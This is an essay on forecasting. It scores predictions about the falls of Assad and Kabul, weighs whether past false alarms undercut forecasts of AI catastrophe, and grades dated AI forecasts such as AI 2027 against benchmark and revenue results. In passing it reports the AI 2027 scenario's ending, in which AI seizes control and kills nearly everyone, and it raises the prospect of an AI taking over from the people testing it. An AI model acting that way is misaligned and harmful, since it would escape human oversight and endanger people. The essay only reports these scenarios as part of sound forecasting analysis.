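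Ehud Barak's forecasts that Assad would fall within weeks were unusually precise, but the broader expectation that he would fall was common. In December 2011 Frederic Hof, a State Department official, told Congress that the Syrian regime was the equivalent of a "dead man walking", though he said it was hard to tell how long it had left. In December 2012 NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said the regime was approaching collapse. The same day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Mikhail Bogdanov, said that an opposition victory could not be ruled out. Wishful thinking can't explain his remark, because Russia was Assad's ally.

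Then Iran and Hezbollah sent fighters, and Russia's air force joined the war in 2015. Assad retook all of Aleppo at the end of 2016, and in 2017 Robert Ford, a former American ambassador to Syria, said that Assad had won. Other governments began to act on that view. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023, and Italy named an ambassador to Damascus in July 2024.

The offensive that ended the regime began four months later, on 27 November. The rebels presented it as a limited operation to stop the government from shelling Idlib province. Aleppo fell within days. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, and the next day his army lost Hama. He fled on 8 December, eleven days after the offensive began.

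Kuran's thresholds apply to Assad's soldiers at least as well as to protesters, since each soldier had to guess whether the others would keep fighting. Each time a city fell, the remaining soldiers learned that others were giving up. Commentators later explained the collapse convincingly by the army's miserable pay, corruption and low morale, but soldiers had been poor and demoralised for years while the regime looked safe.

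So observers first expected Assad to fall too soon, and then, after he had survived for several years, stopped expecting him to fall at all. Suppose a forecaster gave the regime an 80% chance of falling in each of 2011 and 2012, then 20% a year until 2016, and 1% a year after that. Their Brier score for 2011 to 2024 would be 0.17, against 0.07 for someone who said 7% every year. Most of the difference comes from the first two years. But the second mistake mattered more for a diplomat or investor deciding in 2024 whether to return to Damascus.

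Observers reasonably lowered the odds of Assad's fall after 2016, because he had stronger allies and had regained most of the large cities. They were slower to raise the odds again when those allies weakened in 2024. The front lines had also hardly moved since 2020, which made the war look settled, although nobody had tested his army in a major battle since then.

### Kabul in 2021

American officials expected the Afghan government to fall, but they thought it would take much longer. The table gives the intelligence estimates that news organisations reported in the months before the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021.

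| Date of report | Estimate | Time Kabul actually had left |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2021 | The Taliban could control most of the country two or three years after a withdrawal | Less than 5 months |
| 23 June 2021 | The government could fall six months after the withdrawal | 53 days |
| 11 August 2021 | The Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it within 90 | 4 days |

Each new estimate was closer to the truth, but the collapse still came sooner than predicted. The first two were measured from the end of the American withdrawal, and Kabul fell two weeks before the last troops left. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said afterwards that nothing he had seen pointed to a collapse in 11 days.

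Analysts could count the Afghan army's soldiers and weapons but could not tell how many soldiers would fight once they thought the war was lost. The Taliban offered local commanders money and safe passage if they surrendered. Each surrender gave the next garrison less reason to resist, and many cities fell with little fighting.

American analysts had made the opposite mistake about an earlier government in Kabul. In 1988 they judged that the Soviet-backed president, Najibullah, would not long survive the withdrawal of Soviet troops and might fall before it was complete. The last troops left in February 1989, but Najibullah stayed in power until April 1992, by which time Moscow had stopped its aid and one of his most important generals had changed sides.

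## Do past false alarms count against forecasts of AI catastrophe?

For about a century people have predicted that some new technology would soon destroy civilisation, and so far none has. This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates for an AI catastrophe. Sceptics conclude from it that predictions of such a catastrophe will probably fail too, but it is a much weaker reason to think that AI is safe, because AI's safety depends on facts about AI that nobody could learn from failed predictions about other technologies.

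### A century of predicted disasters

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the sceptical case in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium. In his account, the fear of collapse first became popular after the First World War, when writers and politicians expected the next war to end civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out civilisation in Europe. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, then a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sun and cause a global famine. Others expected industrial society to outgrow its food supply, use up its raw materials, poison itself or make the planet too hot to live on.

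Landau-Taylor thinks these fears all spread in much the same way. Researchers describe something that really would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then make a looser case that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats, and the public becomes frightened. People want to hear such stories far more often than disasters happen. After 20 or 30 years without a disaster they lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

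If this is right, widespread fear of AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, since people would probably be afraid of some technology anyway. But it isn't evidence that AI is safe either. If frightening stories spread equally well whether true or false, their popularity shouldn't change our estimate of the danger.

The sceptics' favourite example is Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

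Famines killed fewer than 9 million people worldwide between 1970 and 2022, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, Ehrlich's forecast for one decade was more than 20 times the death toll over those five decades. Later editions moved the famines to the 1980s (Cambridge Blog, 2017), but they didn't happen then either. In 1960, other scientists had predicted a population disaster on an exact day, 13 November 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

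When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times called his predictions "premature". Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) fairly objects that they were simply wrong. A forecast is premature if the event is still coming, but Our World in Data considers famines on the scale of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries unlikely to return. The error did little harm to Ehrlich's standing among scientists. A tribute in a leading scientific journal called him a "visionary", which annoyed Demsas (2026, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*).

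### How much can the failures prove?

Landau-Taylor's essay describes about eight popular fears, if we count the three nuclear ones separately. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. If something has failed to happen on n occasions, and we started with no idea how often it happens, the chance that it happens next time is

1 / (n + 2) = 1 / (8 + 2) = 10%

Laplace's starting point gives predictions of collapse fairly high odds of being right, and a sceptic could reasonably start much lower. The eight fears also overlap, so they count as fewer than eight separate tests. But eight failures alone are not enough reason to dismiss a ninth prediction entirely.

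The number of false alarms also depends on what we count as a failed prediction. Landau-Taylor treats the warnings of the 1920s and 1930s as false alarms because civilisation survived the Second World War. He points out that the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. That is a fair answer to Baldwin, who predicted the end of European civilisation. But the politicians who feared the bombing of cities were right that it was coming, so false alarms of this kind give us little reason to worry less about AI.

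Nuclear winter fits awkwardly in this class for a different reason. It is a claim about what would happen after a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war. Decades of peace between the nuclear powers are evidence against the claim that war was nearly certain, but not evidence about what the smoke would do. Landau-Taylor offers some evidence about the smoke, such as wildfire smoke that cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models predicted. He thinks we should judge every such prediction this way, by arguments about the predicted catastrophe itself. He accepts that technology may destroy civilisation some day and asks only for a complete argument before we believe that it will happen soon.

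### Coffee, tobacco and halibut

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises a cruder version of the sceptical argument, which says that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. The coffee example shows only that alarms can be wrong, which people already knew. Alexander compares the argument to saying that AI is a fish because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

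A longer list of false alarms would count against forecasts of AI catastrophe only if they were more common than warnings that people wrongly ignored, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin until each had harmed many people. Alexander admits that an argument he used to like has the same flaw, because it too rests on a single case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns against calling superintelligence impossible by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

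Landau-Taylor's argument is better than the one about coffee because he describes a whole class of predictions and gives a reason they keep appearing. Still, he chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, so they have the same selection problem as the lists of failed predictions about North Korea and China. Alexander's list has that problem too, and it is also about a different kind of event. Tobacco, for example, has killed far more people than most wars without threatening civilisation. His examples show that people can be too calm about serious harm, but none is a correct warning that civilisation was about to end.

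Some of the usual false alarms were also partly right. The blog algon33 points out that weaving machines put textile workers out of work, and that coffee houses became meeting places for revolutionaries, as kings had feared. The post's claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read difficult books is less convincing, since it gives no evidence. But its main point matters for forecasts of economic disruption, because the weavers correctly predicted their own ruin even though the machines made most people richer in the long run.

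### The patient who keeps raising the dose

Alexander makes a different reply in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it anyway and feels fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and each time nothing happens. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that when someone warns that something "may" happen now, the warning has not failed just because it doesn't happen.

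He is right, but how much the doctor's reputation should suffer depends on the odds the doctor gave, and "may not be safe" could describe either a low risk or a high one. A 10% risk for each of the first three doses implies a 73% chance of surviving all three, so the patient's survival should hardly hurt the doctor's reputation. A 60% risk each time implies only about a 6% chance. In that case the patient has good reason to look for another doctor, but still no good reason to take 1,000 mg.

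Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised a more serious problem with the story. Every drug is deadly at some dose, so the doctor is bound to be right eventually, but people disagree about whether AI becomes deadly at any level of capability. One reader asked how many safe doses the doctor should see before admitting that the drug is harmless. Researchers can answer this for a new drug with careful trials at low doses, but they have no comparable trial for an AI that might be able to take over from the people running the trial.

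### The rule that is almost always right

Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", which includes the story of the queen and the volcano, starts with a security guard who hears occasional noises. It is always the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would do his job equally well. A family doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin is also nearly always right. Alexander counts "This potential threat won't destroy the world" as the same kind of rule.

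The main danger of relying on such experts is a false sense of agreement. Suppose the rule alone justifies 99.9% confidence that a threat is harmless, and our confidence rises to 99.999% after several experts agree. If they were only repeating the rule, they gave us no new information, and we are now treating a danger of one in 1,000 as one in 100,000. Before trusting experts who dismiss an AI catastrophe, we should find out whether they examined the case or merely noticed that it sounded like earlier ones. We should also check whether experts who are alarmed are repeating one another.

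Zvi Mowshowitz replies in his blog post *Rock is Strong* that hardly any real rule is right 99.9% of the time. Someone who always says "nothing ever changes" would have been wrong about cars, aeroplanes, cryptocurrency and several recent dictatorships. He also blames the people who employ the experts. The queen punished the advisers who warned her about the volcano, so they learned to keep quiet. He suggests she should have become suspicious after years without a warning, and should sometimes have planted a false sign near the volcano to see who reported it.

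The early weeks of Covid-19 support this point about rewards. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the outbreak would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No." A week later, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that it was too early to reassure anyone. Zucker reports in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* that Piper had privately told her family to plan for quarantine, but held back in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials. Editors also found plenty of demand for reassurance that January, which counts against the idea that the public always wants to hear about disasters.

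But Mowshowitz defends some people who ignore warnings. If a town gets a hurricane about once every 20 years, and a typical warning means a 2% chance of one, its ships should usually sail despite a warning, because cancelling all those voyages would lose more than the occasional storm. He says the calculation changes when the possible loss is far larger, as with artificial general intelligence or an engineered plague. Alexander concedes that this reasoning has a limit, since anyone could demand any precaution by describing a big enough disaster. Nobody has a good theory of how small a probability has to be before we may ignore it.

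### What quiet years can show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, settles part of this dispute. Suppose we think two views of AI are equally likely to be right. On one, the chance of a catastrophe is 50% a year. On the other, it is 3% a year. Five years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of five such years was 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or 3.1%, on the first view, and 0.97 multiplied by itself five times, or 86%, on the second. The chance that the first view is right is now

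0.031 / (0.031 + 0.859) ≈ 3.5%

The quiet years have almost ruled out the alarming view. The two views together initially implied a 26.5% chance of catastrophe in the next year, and now they imply a little under 5%.

The same years barely help us decide between the 3% view and the view that AI is almost harmless, with a risk of 0.1% a year. If we start at even odds between the two, five years without a catastrophe only lower the chance that the 3% view is right to 46%. The lack of a catastrophe, like North Korea's survival, therefore counts heavily only against the most alarming forecasts.

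This assumes that there was danger in each of the five years under both views. Many people who worry about AI think the danger begins only when AI reaches some capability, such as running a research laboratory without human help. If there was no danger before then under either view, the quiet years before that point were certain under both and should not change our minds. The table shows how much five quiet years should change our minds, depending on how many of them came after the capability arrived.

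| Years in which the two views expected different levels of danger | Chance that the 50% view is right |
|---|---|
| All five | 3.5% |
| The last two | 21% |
| The last one | 34% |
| None so far | 50% |

We can therefore judge a forecast by a quiet period only if we know what the forecaster expected during that period. Otherwise, a careless forecaster can wait five quiet years and then say the dangerous capability was always a little further ahead. Alexander describes sceptics who complain that AI safety researchers did this, panicking about AI trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. A reader of Astral Codex Ten rightly asked who had predicted a disaster at any of those levels. Forecasters who name the capability and a way to test for it in advance can't later claim that they meant a more advanced one.

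Each quiet day is also stronger evidence against a prediction as its deadline approaches. In another reader's example, someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. After 900 quiet days they should still be about 91% sure, but after 990 only about 50%. The chance that it happens the very next day has by then risen from 0.1% to 5%, because so few days are left. A forecaster can therefore reasonably become more worried about tomorrow while becoming less confident that the event will happen at all.

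### Warnings that people act on

A disaster may also fail to happen because people heeded the warning. If a forecaster says a disaster will happen unless people act, and they do act, its absence is consistent with both a correct warning and a mistaken one. To tell which it was, we need evidence about what would have happened if people hadn't acted.

There is strong evidence that the ozone layer would have been badly damaged if governments had not acted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, before governments had agreed to phase out the gases, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Aircraft measurements then linked the loss to chlorine. The Montreal Protocol of 1987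 cut production, the amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere later declined, and the ozone layer began to recover. In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without these controls, and two-thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. The simulation could be wrong, but it is consistent with the damage scientists had already measured.

The millennium bug, or Y2K, is a much less certain case. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. Programmers who found and fixed real faults can fairly say they prevented some failures. One unrepaired fault, in a hospital computer in Sheffield, led to more than 150 pregnant women being given the wrong risk of having a baby with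 Down's syndrome.

But countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less, and they also got through the date without serious trouble. The economist John Quiggin used such comparisons in a 2005 paper to argue that much of the money was wasted. The comparison is imperfect because those countries depended less on old software and could use programs that firms elsewhere had already repaired. Still, it suggests that the repairs prevented many separate faults rather than the breakdown of society that some had predicted.

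Landau-Taylor's list contains at least one more warning that people acted on. He says industrial society "was perfectly able to solve" pollution, but adds that most wealthy countries made the necessary equipment compulsory in the 1970s. Those governments had heard warnings about pollution for years. The clean rivers are therefore evidence that the worst forecasts underestimated what people would do, but they only weakly support the claim that the rivers would have become clean if nobody had complained.

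Ehrlich's forecast can't be defended by saying that new varieties of wheat and rice prevented the famines, though they greatly increased harvests in the 1960s and 1970s. He had written that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so the success of the new varieties is further evidence against his forecast.

Anyone who claims that AI safety work prevented a catastrophe would need evidence as strong as that in the ozone case. Besides the fact that no catastrophe happened, they would have to show what a particular system did before its developers changed it and why that behaviour would have led to disaster.

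### Nobody records an extinction

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, unlike a prediction of famine, nobody would be here to record it. In their 2010 paper *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. They were writing about asteroid impacts, giant volcanic eruptions and similar events. Scientists estimate such risks from traces of past disasters, but a disaster that wiped out our ancestors would fall in the "shadow", the part of history that no observer could have seen, and so could not appear in any record we study.

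Applied to AI, the argument would be that five years without an extinction are no evidence of how high the risk was. Anyone who looks back on those years must have survived them, whether the risk was 50% a year or 3%. A survivor is therefore certain to see no extinction under either estimate, so by Bayes' rule the observation doesn't favor one over the other.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates of the risk in the way survivorship bias would. A count shows why one might agree. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds with a 50% risk of extinction each year and 1,000 with a 3% risk. After five years, people survive in about 31 worlds of the first group and about 859 of the second. If all the survivors conclude that they probably live in a low-risk world, about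 96.5% of them will be right, which matches the answer Bayes' rule gave when we ignored the shadow.

Philosophers often discuss the same question using John Leslie's story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom fire and miss. The natural conclusion is that they probably missed on purpose. It would be odd for the prisoner to say that there is nothing to explain because a dead prisoner would not be wondering about it. Elliott Sober has defended the odd answer, arguing that the prisoner could not have observed anything else, whereas a bystander could have and so may conclude that the misses were deliberate. But a prisoner who decides before the shooting what to believe after surviving it is in the same position as the bystander and should plan to reach the same conclusion. It is hard to see why surviving should be a reason to abandon that plan.

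If the critics are right, years of survival are ordinary evidence about extinction risk, and they weaken a forecast of 50% a year as much as years without a flood would weaken the same forecast about floods. Even if the critics are wrong, the anthropic shadow covers only disasters that leave no observers. Ehrlich's famines would have left billions of survivors, so their absence still counts against his forecasts. The absence of small AI disasters likewise counts against a forecast of AI disasters of all sizes, with many small ones for every large one, because people would have lived to see the small ones.

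A reader of Astral Codex Ten draws a more modest lesson that doesn't depend on settling the dispute. Anyone who asks whether the world has ended before will find that it hasn't, however dangerous their world is, so people who ignore every unprecedented threat would never prevent the first one that could kill them all. Another reader replies that we can imagine so many unprecedented threats that we need some proof of how each would work before acting on it. People had such proof for nuclear weapons once the first bombs had fallen, and for damage to the ozone layer once scientists had measured it, in both cases before the worst could happen.

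## How have dated forecasts about AI turned out?

Forecasters have made dated predictions about AI since the 1950s, and enough of the dates have passed to score some of the predictions. The predictions fall into four kinds: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much it will disrupt jobs and the economy, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that AI becomes impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late.

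The record since 2021 supports the first half of this, because most forecasters underestimated what AI could do. The second half fits jobs but not revenue, which has grown faster than almost anyone outside the AI companies expected. Hardly any forecasts about catastrophe have resolved, so there is little to score.

### Early forecasts of human-level AI

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website, quotes all three predictions. It also quotes Minsky as saying in 1970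 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he later disputed that quotation.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 well-known people whose deadlines for AI passed unmet, and all but one expected too much too soon. The exception is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers could not play competent chess and lost to one in 1967. As with the lists of failed collapse predictions, the method of selection almost guarantees this imbalance, because it leaves out people who thought AI would need 30 years for something it did in two.

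The blogger Dan Luu took a fairer sample, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and scored their successes as well as their failures. The results were still poor. Luu put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, after checking the same list his supporters use to credit him with 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. The worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything and rarely examined their mistakes. Kurzweil, for example, assumed in 2001 that gains in life expectancy would keep accelerating, and predicted unlimited lifespans within about ten years. He has since postponed that date by more than a year for each year that passed.

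The economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold predictions, has the highest score in Luu's comparison, at 100%. As with the Brier score, a good result may only mean that the questions were easy.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem of selecting forecasts by famous people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The paper leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Only the 2047 date fits that habit, since 2061 was 43 years away when the earlier survey was published.

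### Recent forecasts of capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of them. The 38 included questions on four AI benchmarks, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

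| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together, as Jewson recommends, gives the experts a score of about 0.002 and the superforecasters about 0.00003, which is 65 times worse. That exaggerates the difference, because the results are related and one wrong belief about AI would worsen all four forecasts.

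Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. They expected far more progress than occurred in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two earlier contests, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 and 2022, in which forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks. AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later.

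The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium problems, famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

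Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He found that what the company heads expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

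Todd thinks one reason for these errors is that people misread benchmark scores. When capability grows at a steady rate, low scores tend to double, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who see a score go from 2% to 4% may instead expect it to gain only two more points next time.

FrontierMath is also a good test of claims that progress had stalled. Gary Marcus, who later predicted the bust of 2024, published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. The essay set no date and was partly about reliability, so a benchmark can't refute all of it. But the best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024, and anyone who expected little further progress from this kind of AI was badly wrong. In July 2025, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt forecast that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".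 The Navier–Stokes result came about 14 months after Schmidt's forecast.

People who already expected fast progress did much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
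|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, around the time of the survey, which raised some of the starting scores and made forecasting easier for anyone who answered late. Still, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so a person can be right about next year's benchmarks and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive.

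Some recent forecasts of capability were clearly too early. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a miss. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that progress would jump in 2025, perhaps producing an AI that succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. By August no model had reached that level, according to Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The length of task that AI could handle had been doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days but short of the jump Greenblatt had considered.

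In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated 12 hours, though the true number could have been from five to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded, ten months before its deadline, that her forecast was much too conservative. She may be right, but the year isn't over. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time, most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

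### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is the best-known dated forecast of AI takeoff. In its story, AI takes over all the programming at a fictional company, OpenBrain, in early 2027, which leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI takes control of the world and kills nearly everyone by 2030.

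"AI 2027" puts AGI in the year its authors thought most likely, but they thought it would probably take longer. The most likely year can still be an unlikely one, as it was for the fall of the regime with a steady 5% risk. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events. It estimated that, on average across the predictions that could be measured, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the best SWE-Bench Verified score reaching 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, the latest month's multiplied by twelve, was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while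 the assessment put the real leader's advantage at two months at most.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the paper first averages within each category. It explains this choice, though outsiders might have weighted the categories differently.

In August 2026 they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found no sign of this. The biggest error was about public attention, since the survey they had chosen showed no increase in Americans' concern about AI.

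The authors have also revised their dates several times. The table gives their median dates for three milestones. AGI means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same test, with the company's research staff in place of its programmers.

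| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
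| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The AGI dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project wrote because newspapers had reported that Kokotajlo was delaying his date for the end of humanity. The reporters had compared the year he previously considered most likely with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

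The dates then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster progress in programming and also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new ways of estimating the date and gave wide ranges. Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after October 2070.

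The November revision was the most abrupt. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that an outside estimate suggested AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by much more than they had expected. Under their most aggressive August model, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Such a large surprise after three months suggests that they were too confident in their August model, and they may be too confident in the new one.

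These revisions differ from Gordon Chang's, which always moved the predicted date of China's collapse later. If a forecaster's revisions always go in one direction, we can improve the forecast by moving it further that way at once, so the direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then back to December 2030, and then earlier again. The repeated moves to earlier dates up to 2022 suggest that Kokotajlo adjusted too slowly in those years, but the direction has been hard to predict since then.

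Nobody can score the scenario's main claim until the end of 2027. Even then, a miss may be hard to interpret, because the authors have assumed in their forecasts since August that developers go as fast as they technically can.

### How much code AI writes, and how much money it makes

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When that period ended in September, major companies' public estimates of AI's share were around 25% to 30%, according to Keenable, so the forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole.

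Anthropic itself reached the predicted level later. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). September was 18 months after Amodei made his forecast, at the outer edge of the range Todd suggests for forecasts by company heads. But Anthropic makes the model and employs people who are unusually keen to use it, so we can infer little from its figure about a bank or a hospital.

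A 90% share for AI also doesn't mean that people write less code than before. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written a tenth of that themselves, they would have been writing about four and a half times as much as before. They probably weren't, since the filing describes engineers as mostly directing and reviewing, but the percentage alone doesn't show this, because it measures how much of the code came from AI and not how much work AI has replaced.

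Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. This forecast is harder to judge because "join the workforce" can mean different things. AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss. General-purpose agents struggled to find users that year, but Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September.

Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold from $4.7 billion, a figure that was already out of date. Threefold growth from the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was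 almost fivefold.

Superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

Outsiders underestimated the industry's revenue in 2026, but OpenAI, one of its largest companies, reportedly overestimated its own. In October, OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections, according to a news item in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

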